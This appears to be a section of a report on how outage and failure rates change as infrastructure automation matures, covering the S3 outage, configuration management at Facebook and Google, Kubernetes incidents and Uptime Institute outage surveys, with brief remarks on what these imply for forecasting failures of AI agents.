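Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 800, and its clients retry each failed request up to three times. If a brief network fault makes every request fail, the load can climb to 3,200 a second. The overloaded server is so slow that nearly all requests time out, so the clients keep retrying and the load stays at about 3,200 even after the network recovers. If the server had received only 200 requests a second, retries would have raised the load to at most 800, and it would have recovered without help.

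In this example, the system becomes vulnerable at 250 requests a second. A growing service passes that point without any change to its software, and nothing looks wrong until a fault occurs. Unlike in reliability growth, more use makes the system weaker. Operators often knowingly accept this risk, because a system that could survive any surge would need a lot of idle capacity. In the example, they would have to leave three quarters of the server's capacity unused.

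Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and described 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. They list the April 2011 outage at 66.7 hours. Engineers' errors or hidden bugs made up about 45% of the triggers in these cases, and in more than half of the cases operators had to deliberately reduce load before the system could recover. The 22 cases can't provide a failure rate because the researchers were looking for such failures. Their finding that at least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable failures is more useful, although it rests on four cases and on the researchers' judgment about reports that often lacked detail.

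Metastable failures have continued since 2017. *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, a later paper published by Amazon, cites outages at AWS and OpenAI as recent examples.

### The S3 outage of February 2017

Amazon's best-known outage of 2017 began on the morning of February 28, while the team that ran S3, the company's file storage service, was investigating a slow billing system. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an authorized employee followed an established procedure to remove a few servers, but entered one part of the command incorrectly and removed many more. Some of these supported the index, which records where every file in the region is stored, and the system that allocates space for new files.

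Both systems had lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart. Amazon had designed S3 to keep working when servers were removed, and it removed them routinely, but it had not fully restarted these systems in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown much larger in the meantime, and the restart and its safety checks took longer than expected. Customers could not read most files for nearly three hours, and S3 did not return to normal until 1:54 p.m., over four hours after the command. Other Amazon services that stored data in S3 also failed. For the first two hours, Amazon could not update the individual entries on its public status page because the tool it used also depended on S3.

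The long restart suggests that the usual measures of exposure leave out how often operators have run a recovery procedure. S3 had handled a vast number of requests since its last full restart, but that gave its operators no practice in restarting it. An AI agent platform could likewise complete millions of runs without its operators ever having to restore a customer's deleted database.

The outage would have had little effect on S3's annual availability. An interruption of four hours and 17 minutes leaves availability at 99.95% for the year if nothing else goes wrong, so a service could have one such failure every year and still meet a 99.9% target.

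Amazon changed the tool so that it removed servers more slowly and blocked any removal that would take a system below its minimum capacity, and it began to check its other tools for similar gaps. It brought forward a plan to divide the index into smaller parts, so that engineers could restart each part faster and a fault would affect less of the system. It also spread the status page's tool across several regions. The new limit reduced the damage that a wrong command could do, though none of the changes made an engineer less likely to mistype one. The limit would apply equally to a command from a script or an AI agent, provided the agent had to use the same tool and could not change the limit.

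## Configuration-as-code and automated change, 2005 to 2024

By 2017, when Amazon put a limit on its server-removal tool, engineers at the largest companies made many changes by editing configuration files instead of typing commands on live machines. Puppet, a popular tool for applying such files, came out in 2005. By early 2014, one server running its rival Chef controlled a cluster of about 15,000 machines at Facebook, according to AIwire (2014). *Really large scale systems configuration* (Dibowitz) gives Facebook's goal as having four people manage tens of thousands of machines that were not all alike.

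### From a file to the whole fleet

*Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes how configuration changes reached the company's servers. Facebook's engineers and their tools made thousands of these changes a day. A change might show a new feature to 1% of users, shift traffic between regions, or set how much memory a program could use for caching.

An engineer edits a file, and programs called validators check that the new values obey rules set by developers. A colleague then reviews the change as if it were program code. If the change affects the website, software also tests it in a sandbox isolated from real users.

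The next step is a canary test, a trial on a few live machines. The test might start with 20 servers and then expand to a full cluster of several thousand. Software compares these servers with others still on the old configuration. If users click on noticeably fewer links, for example, the test fails and the tool automatically restores the old version, which engineers call a rollback.

The canary test took about ten minutes. After that, a change reached hundreds of thousands of servers on several continents in about 15 seconds, too little time for anyone to notice a mistake and stop it.

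Automating configuration changes can replace many small incidents with one outage, even when the total number of broken servers stays the same. Suppose a company changes a setting on 10,000 servers, and administrators working by hand get one server in a thousand wrong. Each change breaks ten servers, which a large service can easily survive, and 1,000 changes break 10,000 in total. Now suppose that software applies every configuration file perfectly, but one file in a thousand contains a mistake. Over 1,000 changes, the software also breaks 10,000 servers, but it breaks them all in a single change.

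A canary test on 20 servers that catches nine bad files out of ten would cut the average damage from 10,000 servers per bad file to about 1,000. Almost all the remaining damage comes from the one bad file in ten that passes, so the company would gain much more from a better test than from a smaller trial group. Rollback is also limited, since it restores the old file but not any data that a program deleted because of the new one.

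### Configuration incidents at Facebook

Configuration management played a part in 16% of Facebook's high-impact incidents over three months, according to Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, a summary of the same research. Some errors were typos and other easily detected mistakes. Others had effects on load that were hard to predict, and the rest involved an underlying fault in the code.

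Calculating the risk per change also requires the number of incidents. If Facebook had 100 high-impact incidents in those three months, 16 of them caused by changes, and made 3,000 changes a day, that would be 16 incidents in 270,000 changes, or about one per 17,000. The peak number of daily changes grew by 180% in ten months. If total changes grew as fast, the number of incidents per change would have fallen even if incidents had doubled.

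The 2016 review *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* points out that configuration changes outnumbered code changes by orders of magnitude. They might turn up in many incident reports simply because engineers make so many of them. Surfing Complexity's *Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?* (2021) rejects this explanation and holds that the effect is real. Both views could be partly right. The average configuration change at Facebook was probably safer than the average code release, but a bad one could reach every server within seconds.

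The checks worked only if engineers acted on the results. In one case an engineer ignored a failed canary test, and the change caused crashes through a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of events. Another question in the 2016 review is whether canary tests can catch problems that develop slowly, such as memory leaks. A ten-minute test could easily have missed a leak like the one behind Amazon's storage outage of October 2012.

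### Google's network failures

In *Evolve or Die* (2016), Govindan, Minei and colleagues analyzed all 103 post-mortems that Google had written about network failures over two years. Nearly 70 of the failures occurred during a management operation, such as a software upgrade or a component replacement, on the affected part of the network, though the operation wasn't always the cause.

The two-thirds share is notable because most devices probably had no operations under way most of the time. Google scheduled only 58 operations in a typical week across a global network.

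At 58 a week, Google would have scheduled about 6,000 operations in two years. Govindan and colleagues warn against dividing the 70 post-mortems by this total to get a failure rate, which would be 1.2%. Google wrote a post-mortem only for new kinds of failure, so the 70 leaves out repeats, and the 58 leaves out some automated operations. For the same reason, the researchers could not calculate how the failure rate changed over time.

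More than 30 of the failures cut off traffic completely, often to whole clusters. About 80% of all the failures lasted between 10 and 100 minutes, while Google's target for its most important traffic allowed only a few minutes of downtime a month.

Several failures occurred because a plan or script did not match the network it was applied to. In one case, engineers planned to power down 30% of a cluster's switches at a time and expected to lose about 30% of its capacity, but they lost more than half because of how the power and network were laid out. In another, a script for upgrading software turned connections off and on in a specific order. Google had since introduced a new way of grouping links that needed a slightly different order, and the unchanged script cut a cluster off from both of the company's long-distance networks.

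Govindan and colleagues recommend small, frequent changes to the network, because they are easier to check and give engineers regular practice with the procedures. Amazon's S3 outage, in which engineers had to restart systems they had not fully restarted for years, supports the point about practice. Google reports that availability rose while its network grew many times larger, but it also adopted new safeguards during that time, so the frequent changes may not explain the improvement.

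### The disk-erasing failure

*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, describes an automation failure that erased almost an entire class of machines. Google kept racks of servers in other companies' data centers to answer users' connections and store copies of popular content near them. When Google retired a rack, software overwrote all its disks and a separate system checked that they were blank.

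The retirement software once failed just after it had erased a rack, and engineers restarted the process from the beginning to find out why. The software looked for machines in the rack that still needed erasing, correctly found none, and passed an empty list to the next step, which treated it as "everything". Within minutes, the software had wiped the disks of nearly all the machines Google kept at such sites worldwide.

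Very few users noticed. Google's own data centers had enough spare capacity to take over, so the main effect was slightly slower service. Engineers spent most of two days reinstalling the machines and the following weeks adding checks to the automation, including a limit on how fast it could act. They also made the retirement process idempotent, so running it twice has the same effect as running it once.

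Google's deletion affected far more machines than the one at PocketOS, but those machines held only copies, whereas the PocketOS deletion included the backups. Each would count as one incident, and Google's would barely change an availability figure.

A rate limit helps when there are many things to delete. If software can erase at most 100 machines an hour and an engineer stops it after 30 minutes, the company loses 50 machines instead of 10,000. The limit gives no protection when a single deletion removes the only copy, so agents with access to a production database need other safeguards, such as a delay before deletion becomes permanent or backups that the agent can't reach.

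### How operators added safeguards

Some safeguards followed directly from incidents. An engineer at Google meant to drain two devices (move traffic off them), but a misconfigured wildcard, a pattern that matches many names, drained hundreds. Google began to require two lists for large operations, one of devices to drain and one of devices to leave alone, taken from different data sources. If the lists conflict, the software does not proceed. Google also gave engineers "big red buttons" that immediately turn off a new feature and restore the old one.

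Staged rollout is harder to trace to a single incident, since Google already used canary tests at the start of the two years that *Evolve or Die* covers. Rolling out new software to the switches that connect racks of servers could take several weeks. Engineers might start with 0.1% of the switches in a small cluster and watch them for days before going further. Some failures happened during these trials, when fewer machines were at risk. But a staged rollout would not have caught VMware's 2008 expiry fault, because the affected hosts showed no symptoms until the expiry date.

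Facebook, renamed Meta in 2021, automated its canary tests in stages. According to Meta's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, engineers at first tried a new setting on one machine and watched the results themselves. Later they wrote test plans that software could run, and a tool called AutoCanary started the right tests automatically. AutoCanary initially relied on service owners to list the settings that could affect their services. These lists were hard to complete and went out of date, so Meta had the tool track which settings each service actually used.

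Adoption was still voluntary, and large incidents caused by configuration were becoming more frequent. Meta responded with a campaign that doubled the tool's coverage, which eventually reached over 80% of the services whose failure could cause a large incident. After the campaign, configuration changes caused a declining proportion of large incidents. This is encouraging, but the proportion could also have declined because other causes grew, and Meta added other protections at about the same time.

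More tests also meant more false alarms. A change must pass every test, so the chance that a safe change gets through is the product of the individual chances. In Meta's example, a safe change has an 86% chance of passing three tests. Adding three more, one of them very unreliable, reduces the chance to 23%, and skipping the unreliable one raises it to 76%. Meta therefore built a program that repeatedly runs each test on a change to a setting that no service uses. AutoCanary skips tests that often fail on this harmless change. Meta knows of one large incident that a skipped test might have caught.

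Engineers who see too many false alarms begin to ignore the real ones. Companies that put automatic checks on AI agents face the same trade-off. If 20 independent checks each wrongly block 2% of safe actions, about a third of all safe actions will fail at least one check.

### Seven years of network incidents at Facebook

Most of the records so far lack a denominator. *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* (Meza, Xu and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to a maturation curve because it divides Facebook's network incidents for each year from 2011 to 2017 by the number of active devices. It draws on thousands of internal incident reports that engineers wrote and their colleagues reviewed.

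The study covers Facebook's move from its older "cluster" networks to the "fabric" networks it introduced in 2015. In the cluster networks, large switches from outside vendors connected the racks, and people usually had to repair them. In the fabric networks, many simpler switches connected the racks, and software managed and often repaired them. Both designs used rack switches, which connect the servers in a rack, and core devices, which link data centers.

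| Device | Year | Incidents per device per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster aggregation switches (the largest in the older design) | 2013 | 1.7 |
| Cluster aggregation switches | 2014 | 1.5 |
| Core devices | 2017 | 0.22 |
| Cluster switches, all types | 2017 | 0.011 |
| Fabric switches, all types | 2017 | 0.003 |
| Rack switches | 2017 | 0.0009 |

The rates for 2017 are the 8,760 hours in a year divided by the average time between incidents. The average times for cluster and fabric switches appear only in an earlier draft by Meza and colleagues. They imply that cluster switches had 3.2 times as many incidents as fabric switches, but the ratio in the published version is 2.8.

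The rate of the least severe incidents per device grew almost exponentially until 2015 and then declined. These incidents made up 82% of the total in 2017. According to the draft, there were 9.4 times as many incidents in 2017 as in 2011, and the number of switches grew in proportion to Facebook's staff. The company's annual reports show that the staff grew from 3,200 to about 25,100, a factor of 7.8. Incidents per device were therefore probably about 20% higher in 2017 than in 2011. This rough estimate suggests that the improvement after 2015 had only about made up for the earlier deterioration.

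For the cluster aggregation switches, the average time between incidents rose about a hundredfold between 2014 and 2016. Engineers had often repaired these switches while they were carrying traffic, until new rules required them to drain the traffic first. Facebook was also replacing the switches, and the draft mentions that their software changed less as a result. The published version omits this explanation. If it is right, part of the improvement came from fewer changes to each device, and the failure rate per change may have fallen much less than a hundredfold.

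A forecaster who fitted the power law for reliability growth to the years before 2015 would have found a β above 1 and predicted further deterioration. Reliability instead improved because of a new procedure and a new design, neither of which anyone could have predicted from the earlier failure counts. Similarly, a trend in agent failures could change abruptly if companies restrict what agents can do or replace the model.

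Software resolved most device faults before they became incidents. In April 2018 it resolved 99.7% of rack-switch problems, leaving one in 397 for a person by the draft's count. It also resolved 99.5% of problems with one type of fabric switch and 75% of those with core devices, many of which ran vendor software that was incompatible with the repair system.

Those percentages make the software look more capable than it was. Half of the repairs consisted of turning a port off and on again, and another 32% consisted of restarting a service after a configuration file backup failed. In at least 8.5% of the cases counted as repairs, the software only collected details and called a technician. The incident rate for rack switches rose during the study, even though Facebook began automating their repair in 2013. The rate stayed very low, but there were so many of these switches that they accounted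 for about 28% of network incidents in 2017.

Routine maintenance caused 17% of the incidents in Facebook's network, hardware 13%, misconfiguration 13%, software bugs 12% and accidents such as unplugging the wrong device 11%. Engineers could not determine the cause of another 29%. An earlier study of another network had attributed 38% of incidents to misconfiguration. Meza and colleagues suggest that Facebook's share was lower partly because it reviewed every configuration change and usually tested it on a few devices first. Facebook had also reduced manual work on the devices. *Robotron*, by Sung, Tie and colleagues, describes a system that turned an engineer's design into settings for each device.

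Incidents took longer to resolve as the network grew, partly because the safeguards required fixes to go through more review and testing. A company that measured only recovery time would have seen its performance get worse.

### Defects in the scripts themselves

Infrastructure scripts contain bugs like any other program. In *Bugs in Infrastructure as Code* (2018), Rahman, Elder and colleagues had 89 raters sort defects by type and compared the results with those from 26 other software systems. They recommended that teams put more effort into code inspection, automated analysis and unit tests.

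Rahman and colleagues later built a fuller classification from 1,448 changes that fixed defects in OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform, and asked 66 practitioners whether they agreed with it. One of its categories is a lack of idempotency, the same weakness that Google removed after the disk-erasing failure. *A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code* (2025), which set out to replicate that work, notes that it covered only Puppet scripts and may not apply to scripts in other languages.

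The replication also cites a study by Bessghaier and colleagues in which 74% of infrastructure files had quality problems, and those files needed nearly four times as many modifications. The problems may have caused the extra modifications, but frequent editing also gives engineers more chances to introduce problems.

None of these studies measures how often scripts fail in use. They count a typo caught in review and an error that erases a fleet of machines as one defect each. The studies are useful to a forecaster mainly as a guide to what can go wrong.

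### Change failure rates in the DORA surveys

Change failure rate is a standard measure of failures per change, the unit of exposure here. It is the percentage of changes to live systems that degrade the service and need a fix, such as a rollback or an urgent patch. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group that Google acquired in 2018, collects this rate by surveying software teams.

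DORA sorts respondents into groups by their speed and stability. Its *State of DevOps* reports gave these rates (it published none for 2020):

| Survey | Elite | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0–15% | 0–15% | 0–15% | 46–60% |
| 2019 | 0–15% | 0–15% | 0–15% | 46–60% |
| 2021 | 0–15% | 16–30% | 16–30% | 16–30% |
| 2022 | no such group | 0–15% | 16–30% | 46–60% |
| 2023 | 5% | 10% | 15% | 64% |
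| 2024 | 5% | 20% | 10% | 40% |

Different people answer DORA's survey each year, and DORA redraws the groups from their answers, so the table does not show a maturation curve. An "elite" team in 2018 might not have qualified in 2024. Until 2022 respondents chose their failure rate from a set of ranges, and a team that improved from 14% to 2% would have stayed in the same range. From 2023 they gave a percentage. In 2024 DORA labelled one group "high" and another "medium" because the first delivered faster, even though the first group's changes failed twice as often.

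The average, weighted by each group's share of respondents, was about 20% in 2023 and 19% in 2024, which is no real change. The same 2024 report linked greater use of AI to less stable delivery. The averages come from people's memories or estimates of their own teams' results and include small faults that no customer noticed, so they can't be compared directly with Facebook's or Google's incidents.

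## Containers and Kubernetes, 2013 to 2024

Containers spread quickly after Docker, a tool for building and running them, appeared in 2013. A container shares the operating system of the machine it runs on, so it starts faster and uses less memory than a virtual machine. A company may run thousands of containers, too many for people to assign to machines and restart by hand. Kubernetes, which Google released in 2014, automates this work. It applies its instructions continuously, while most configuration tools apply a file when someone runs them or at set intervals.

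### The control loop

An engineer tells Kubernetes what should be running on a cluster, the group of machines it manages. Programs called controllers compare this desired state with the actual state and act to remove any difference. The *Controllers* page of the official Kubernetes documentation compares them to a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off to bring the room to the chosen temperature.

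Suppose an engineer asks for five copies of a payment program. The API server, which receives all requests to the control plane, records the number in a database called etcd. A controller finds no copies running and requests five, a scheduler picks machines for them, and a program on each machine starts the containers. If a machine later breaks and two copies stop running, the controller counts three and requests two more, without anyone having to work out why the copies disappeared.

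Suppose the engineer types 0 instead of 5. The controller counts five running copies when the specified number is zero, so it stops them all. It would do the same if the 0 were intentional, because it only compares the two numbers. It will also stop any copy a colleague restarts by hand until someone corrects the number in etcd.

Skyscanner, a travel search company, had a failure of this kind on August 24, 2021. According to iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, an engineer made an edit to a template that was supposed to change nothing, but it left out the characters that mark where values go. The template then produced no usable list of services. A tool called Argo CD compared that result with the running services and deleted 478 of them. Google's disk-erasing software had made much the same error when it treated an empty list as "everything".

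*Deleting Production in a Few Easy Steps (and How to Fix It)*, from the database company InfluxData, describes the same result from a different cause. The company's configuration contained two objects with the same name, and Argo CD applied the last one listed. This replaced the company's core database program and deleted an entire production environment.

### Injecting wrong values

In *Mutiny! How does Kubernetes fail, and what can we do about it?*, Barletta, Cinque and colleagues (2024) measured how often one wrong value spreads through a cluster. In early trials, they used standard tools to inject simple faults, such as crashes and delays, into Kubernetes' components, and the system always recovered. They then built a tool that alters data on its way from the API server to etcd. They ran 8,782 experiments on a cluster of five virtual machines, injecting one error per experiment while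 Kubernetes was starting programs, adding copies of them or moving copies off a failed machine.

The error caused a cluster-wide failure in 282 experiments (3.2%). In 245 of these, the cluster stalled, meaning running programs stayed up but Kubernetes could no longer respond properly to changes or crashes, much like the VMware hosts in August 2008. The other 37 were outages that affected many or all programs. Another 24% of errors left a program with too many or too few resources, and 68% had no noticeable effect on the cluster.

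The results differ sharply by type of error:

| Type of error | Experiments | Stalls | Outages | Share with cluster-wide failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit flipped | 5,217 | 134 | 7 | 2.7% |
| Value replaced | 3,060 | 111 | 30 | 4.6% |
| Update lost | 505 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

None of the lost updates caused a cluster-wide failure, although about 17 would have if they had been as dangerous as the other errors. Controllers keep comparing the desired state with the actual state, so a later comparison can make up for a lost update. But a wrong value that looks valid becomes the new desired state.

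In one example, a single flipped bit changed a label that a controller used to identify its containers. The controller could no longer find them, so it kept creating new ones, which had high priority and pushed every other program off the machines. About half of the errors with the most severe effects were in fields like this one, which record what belongs to what.

Barletta and colleagues repeated the most damaging experiments with three control-plane machines, each with its own copy of etcd. They found that the extra machines made no significant difference, because all three copies held the same wrong value. In more than 85% of the experiments, the user who had requested the change received no error message, since the API server confirms only that it has stored a request.

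The 3.2% is probably too high for a random error, because after the first round the researchers ran additional experiments on the fields that had already caused the worst failures. The cluster was also tiny, and a large one could respond differently.

### Bugs in operators

Kubernetes' built-in controllers can keep five copies of a program running, but upgrading a database safely takes steps specific to that database. Developers therefore write extra controllers called operators, named after the people whose work they automate.

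Xu, Gao and Wei (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Kubernetes Operator Bugs*, searched the public issue trackers of 36 operators and selected 210 bugs from 3,049 reports. In 60% of these bugs, the operator read the state of the system incorrectly or failed to detect a change. Only 9% needed a fault such as a crashed machine or a broken network connection, so ordinary requests were enough to trigger most of them. More than half (54%) caused only silent failures, such as the system settling into a state that nobody had requested without reporting an error.

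In *Who Watches the Watchers?*, Gu, Tang and colleagues studied 412 failures of 13 Kubernetes operators. They traced 215 of these to interactions between the operator and other software or its users. Of those 215, 108 (50.2%) caused a full outage of the managed application, so at least 26% of all 412 failures did. Another 3.3% of the 215 silently lost data.

Neither study gives the share of bugs that led to cluster-wide failure. Xu and colleagues have no such category, and each outage in the other study affected one application. But operators can bring down a whole cluster. *How to Not Destroy Your Kubernetes Clusters* (Ding, 2022) describes a custom load balancer that deleted all the service objects, which programs use to reach each other, in a cluster of 2,000 machines.

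One operator for the PostgreSQL database shows how slowly such software can mature. It handled failover, promoting a standby copy of the database when the main copy failed. In one bug, it tried to promote a copy that was still starting up, never tried again, and caused an outage. In another, it promoted a copy that had fallen behind, which lost data. A later bug made it pass over the only copies eligible for promotion. Developers fixed the failover code at least three times, and each time they learned of a condition they hadn't known about. This is reliability growth, but many such conditions remain undiscovered in mature operators. Gu and colleagues built a testing tool that found 86 new bugs in six popular operators.

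They also include AI agents among the users who may set an operator's desired state. An operator would act on an agent's mistake as it would on an engineer's.

### Spotify's deleted clusters

In the May 2019 talk *How Spotify Accidentally Deleted All Its Kube Clusters with No User Impact*, Xia (2019) described how an engineer at the music service meant to delete a test cluster and instead deleted a production cluster of 50 machines. No one could stop the deletion once it had begun. Restoring the cluster took three and a quarter hours because the scripts for creating clusters had bugs, the documentation was incomplete, and a failed attempt had to restart from the beginning.

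To prevent another accident, the team began describing its clusters in files for Terraform, a configuration-as-code tool. A month later, this safeguard caused a second incident. Test runs of proposed changes had unexpectedly altered the shared record of what existed, and engineers merged two changes in the wrong order, which deleted a cluster. They first tried to recreate it but lacked the permissions. Granting those permissions changed Terraform's view of the clusters and made matters worse. The incident lasted from 8 p.m. to 5 a.m.

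According to Xia, listeners noticed nothing. Spotify still classed Kubernetes as a beta product and had advised its teams to move only some copies of each service onto it. The rest ran on ordinary virtual machines. Once engineers had removed the deleted containers from the internal directory of services, all traffic went to the remaining copies. One team had to add virtual machines to carry the load. A case study published by Kubernetes likewise describes the migration as running in parallel with Spotify's older container system, with only a small percentage of the fleet moved.

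The same mistake disrupted services at the UK Ministry of Justice in September 2020. *Incident on 2020-09-21* (2020) records that a script for deleting a test cluster destroyed parts of a live one, and that some people could not reach services running on it. Staff repaired the damage in 38 minutes and closed the incident after three hours and 14 minutes.

Spotify was protected because it was early in its migration. By the time of the talk, it had told teams they could run their services entirely on Kubernetes, and it planned to protect those services by spreading each one over several clusters. Until that work was finished, a deletion could have done more harm than before, even if deletions had become rarer. The same could happen with any new technology, since companies often keep the old system running at first. A forecaster who sees little damage in the early years should check whether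 the old system was limiting it.

### Reddit's upgrade

On March 14, 2023, the discussion site Reddit was down for 314 minutes. Gergely retells the company's post-mortem in *Interesting Learnings from Outages (Real-World Engineering Challenges #10)*. Just after 19:00 UTC, an engineer began upgrading one of Reddit's most important clusters from Kubernetes 1.23 to 1.24. Everything seemed fine for about two minutes, and then the site went down.

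The new version had changed the name of a label on the cluster's machines. Part of Reddit's network setup depended on the old name, so the network failed across the whole cluster. Engineers did not know this at the time, and they spent an hour or two trying to repair the cluster before deciding to restore it from a backup, which guaranteed hours more downtime. They had never done this restore in production and had to improvise parts of it.

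Reddit's engineers saw the label as only the immediate cause of the outage. Nearly every critical cluster had its own peculiarities, and they wrote that this inconsistency had "caused more outages than we can easily track". A successful upgrade of one cluster was therefore weak evidence that the next would succeed. The outage came after three years in which the site had met its daily reliability targets increasingly often.

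Spotify's listeners were spared mainly because the company had working copies outside Kubernetes, rather than because it had practiced recovery. Spotify had already tested its backups and ran recovery drills, while Reddit was attempting an unfamiliar restore. Yet Spotify's first restoration took over three hours and its second incident lasted nine, compared with roughly three to four hours for Reddit's restore. Practice helped later, when Spotify's engineers could restore larger clusters in an hour.

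Reddit eventually made its clusters more alike and faster to build by writing more controllers of its own, increasing the number from four to 12 in 2024. Building a cluster used to take more than 30 hours and over 100 steps, and now takes about two hours, according to The New Stack's *Reddit No Longer Haunted by Drifting Kubernetes Configurations* (2025). Reddit has therefore reduced the risk from inconsistent clusters, but it relies more on the kind of software that Xu and Gu studied.

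Better testing before an upgrade would help only up to a point. Morrison (2026) argues in *Stop reading changelogs* that no test cluster can fully replicate production and offers a simulator as a cheaper substitute. The simulator does not cover networking, which is what failed at Reddit.

A test can also miss a failure simply because the test cluster is too small. In December 2024, OpenAI lost nearly all its services for about four hours after it installed new monitoring software. Willison, in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, quotes the company's explanation that every machine began making requests that took more work to process in larger clusters. The total load therefore grew with the square of the number of machines. A cluster of 2,000 machines would have had 10,000 times the load of a test cluster of 20. Ahmet, an engineer who has similar monitoring programs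 on every machine, commented that the outage was relatable.

### The missing failure rate

Nobody appears to have published container incident rates for the years of adoption, so there is no reliability trend to compare with Facebook's network data. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, includes 11 empirical studies of failures but warns that their results can't be compared because they cover different systems and use different measures.

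Public failure stories are a poor source of failure rates. Barletta and colleagues collected 81 of them but declined to calculate rates, because companies tend to write about their worst failures and leave out details. Fifteen of the 81 (19%) were cluster outages, compared with 1.3% of the errors that affected the cluster in the experiments. The lab and the real world differ in other ways, but companies' choice of which failures to publish probably explains much of this gap.

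The number of stories is also weak evidence about the trend. The newest entry in *Kubernetes Failure Stories*, a public list at k8s.af, is Reddit's 2023 outage. The list omits later failures such as OpenAI's, so its lack of newer entries doesn't show that Kubernetes stopped failing.

The rate of cluster-wide failures from wrong values equals the rate at which wrong values reach etcd, multiplied by the share of those values that cause such a failure. From their experiments, Barletta and colleagues estimated that share at 3.2%. At that share, a cluster would fail this way about once in 31 years if one wrong value reached its etcd each year, and about 1.7 times a year if one arrived every week. No public data show which rate of arrival is closer to the truth, or whether wrong values became rarer as engineers gained experience.

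Post-mortems are more useful for estimating how long recovery takes. Full recovery took between three and nine hours at Spotify, Reddit and the Ministry of Justice. That is a reasonable starting range for a badly damaged cluster, though minor cases rarely get a write-up. Post-mortems can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen. Spotify had two in about a month on three production clusters, or about eight per cluster per year, but Xia gave the talk because that month was so unusual.

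## Outage rates in mature infrastructure, 2020 to 2026

By 2020 virtual machines, public clouds, configuration files and containers were all in routine use, so the years since then show the late part of their maturation curves. Uptime Institute, a company that certifies and advises data centers, has tracked outages in two ways over this period. Once a year it asks operators whether they have had an outage, and it also collects outages from the news, social media and company statements. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, published both series:

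| Year | Operators reporting an outage in the past three years | Implied outages per operator per year | Publicly reported outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 74% | 0.45 | 118 |
| 2021 | 69% | 0.39 | 109 |
| 2022 | 60% | 0.31 | 111 |
| 2023 | 55% | 0.27 | 110 |
| 2024 | 53% | 0.25 | 119 |
| 2025 | 50% | 0.23 | 122 |

The share of operators reporting an outage fell by a third, while the number of publicly reported outages barely changed. That number had risen from 27 in 2016 to 57 in 2017, 71 in 2018 and 165 in 2019. According to Uptime Institute, fewer than half of operators reported an outage in the 2026 survey.

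### Why the two series differ

The survey measures exposure, because each answer covers one operator over three years, but the public count does not. If the world had 10,000 data centers like those in the survey, they would have had about 4,500 outages a year at the 2020 rate, and the 118 public reports would cover 2.6% of them. At the 2025 rate, they would have had about 2,300 outages, and the 122 public reports would cover 5.3%. The two series would agree if the number of data centers had doubled, or if journalists now reported twice as large a share of outages.

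Both numbers have probably grown. Donnellan and colleagues note that news and social media report more outages than they used to, including many trivial ones. Uptime only began collecting public reports in 2016, so some of the early rise may come from better searching. It later stopped collecting the smallest outages, which may explain part of the drop after 2019.

The public list also includes events that have little to do with data centers. Damage to fiber-optic cables was the leading cause of listed outages in 2025, and three of the ten major outages Uptime describes from that year were ransomware attacks. The list also overrepresents bad outages. In 2025, 34% of those listed were serious or severe, compared with 10% in the survey. Uptime rates the accuracy of public reports as poor and that of its surveys as fair to good.

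### From survey answers to a yearly rate

Let r be the average number of outages per operator per year. If outages occur independently and all operators have the same r, the chance of going three years without one is e^(−3r). When a share p of operators reports at least one outage, the rate is therefore

r = −ln(1 − p) / 3.

For 2020 this gives −ln(1 − 0.74) / 3 = 0.45 outages a year, and for 2025 it gives −ln(1 − 0.50) / 3 = 0.23. The rate fell by about 12% a year on average, which a forecaster could use as a rate of improvement for mature infrastructure. The decline was 16% a year until 2023 and 7% a year after that. With about 750 respondents, each recent percentage has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the last drop, from 53% to 50%, could be due to chance.

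The calculated rates are too low because some operators have outages more often than others. If half of them averaged one outage a year and the other half never had any, about 48% would report an outage within three years. The formula would convert this to 0.21 outages a year, but the true average would be 0.5. The 12% annual fall is more reliable than the rates, provided the mix of good and bad operators has stayed much the same.

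The three-year question also smooths the trend, because each survey covers about two of the same years as the one before. If the true rate dropped suddenly from 0.45 to 0.20, the next three annual surveys would show a steady decline, to 0.37, 0.28 and then 0.20.

Different people answer the survey each year, and the question has changed too. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2024* (2024) reports that operators used to answer for their organization's largest site and now answer for the one they know best. This could have lowered the figures, because a smaller site has less equipment that can break, but Uptime's control questions suggested that the effect was minor.

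Uptime Institute was slow to accept that outages were declining. Its *Annual outage analysis 2022* still stated that "overall outage rates are not falling". Its *Annual Outage Analysis 2023* described evidence of a gradual fall but advised readers to treat all outage data skeptically.

Improved reliability may not explain the whole fall in outages. Uptime Institute mainly credits investment in spare equipment, and between 33% and 39% of operators had added redundancy to their power or cooling systems. But it also suggested that supply problems after the pandemic had delayed maintenance and upgrades, work that sometimes causes outages, and that outages might rebound. The surveys through 2026 show no rebound. The move to the cloud is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a company that moves its software to a cloud provider may have fewer outages in its own data center and more that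 begin at the provider.

A second Uptime survey covers all outages of IT services, wherever they begin. In 2026 nearly one in five respondents had gone three years without an outage, up from about one in ten in 2024. By the same formula, the rate also fell, from about 0.77 to 0.54 outages a year, but it remains more than twice the rate of data center outages in the first survey.

### What did not fall

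Operators who report an outage also rate the severity of their worst one in the past three years. In 2025, 39% of them called it negligible, which makes the rate of 0.23 outages a year less alarming, and 10% called it serious or severe. The serious or severe share was 20% in 2021 and 14% in 2022, and it has stayed near one in ten since 2023. Uptime Institute (2026) reported about one in ten again in July.

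Because operators grade their worst outage, these answers also show how many had at least one serious or severe outage: about 14% of all operators in 2021, 5.5% in 2023 and 5% in 2025. This implies that an operator would have one such outage every 20 years at the 2021 rate, every 53 years at the 2023 rate and every 58 years at the 2025 rate. These outages became much rarer between 2021 and 2023, but the change since then is too small to distinguish from chance because only about 38 respondents reported one in 2025.

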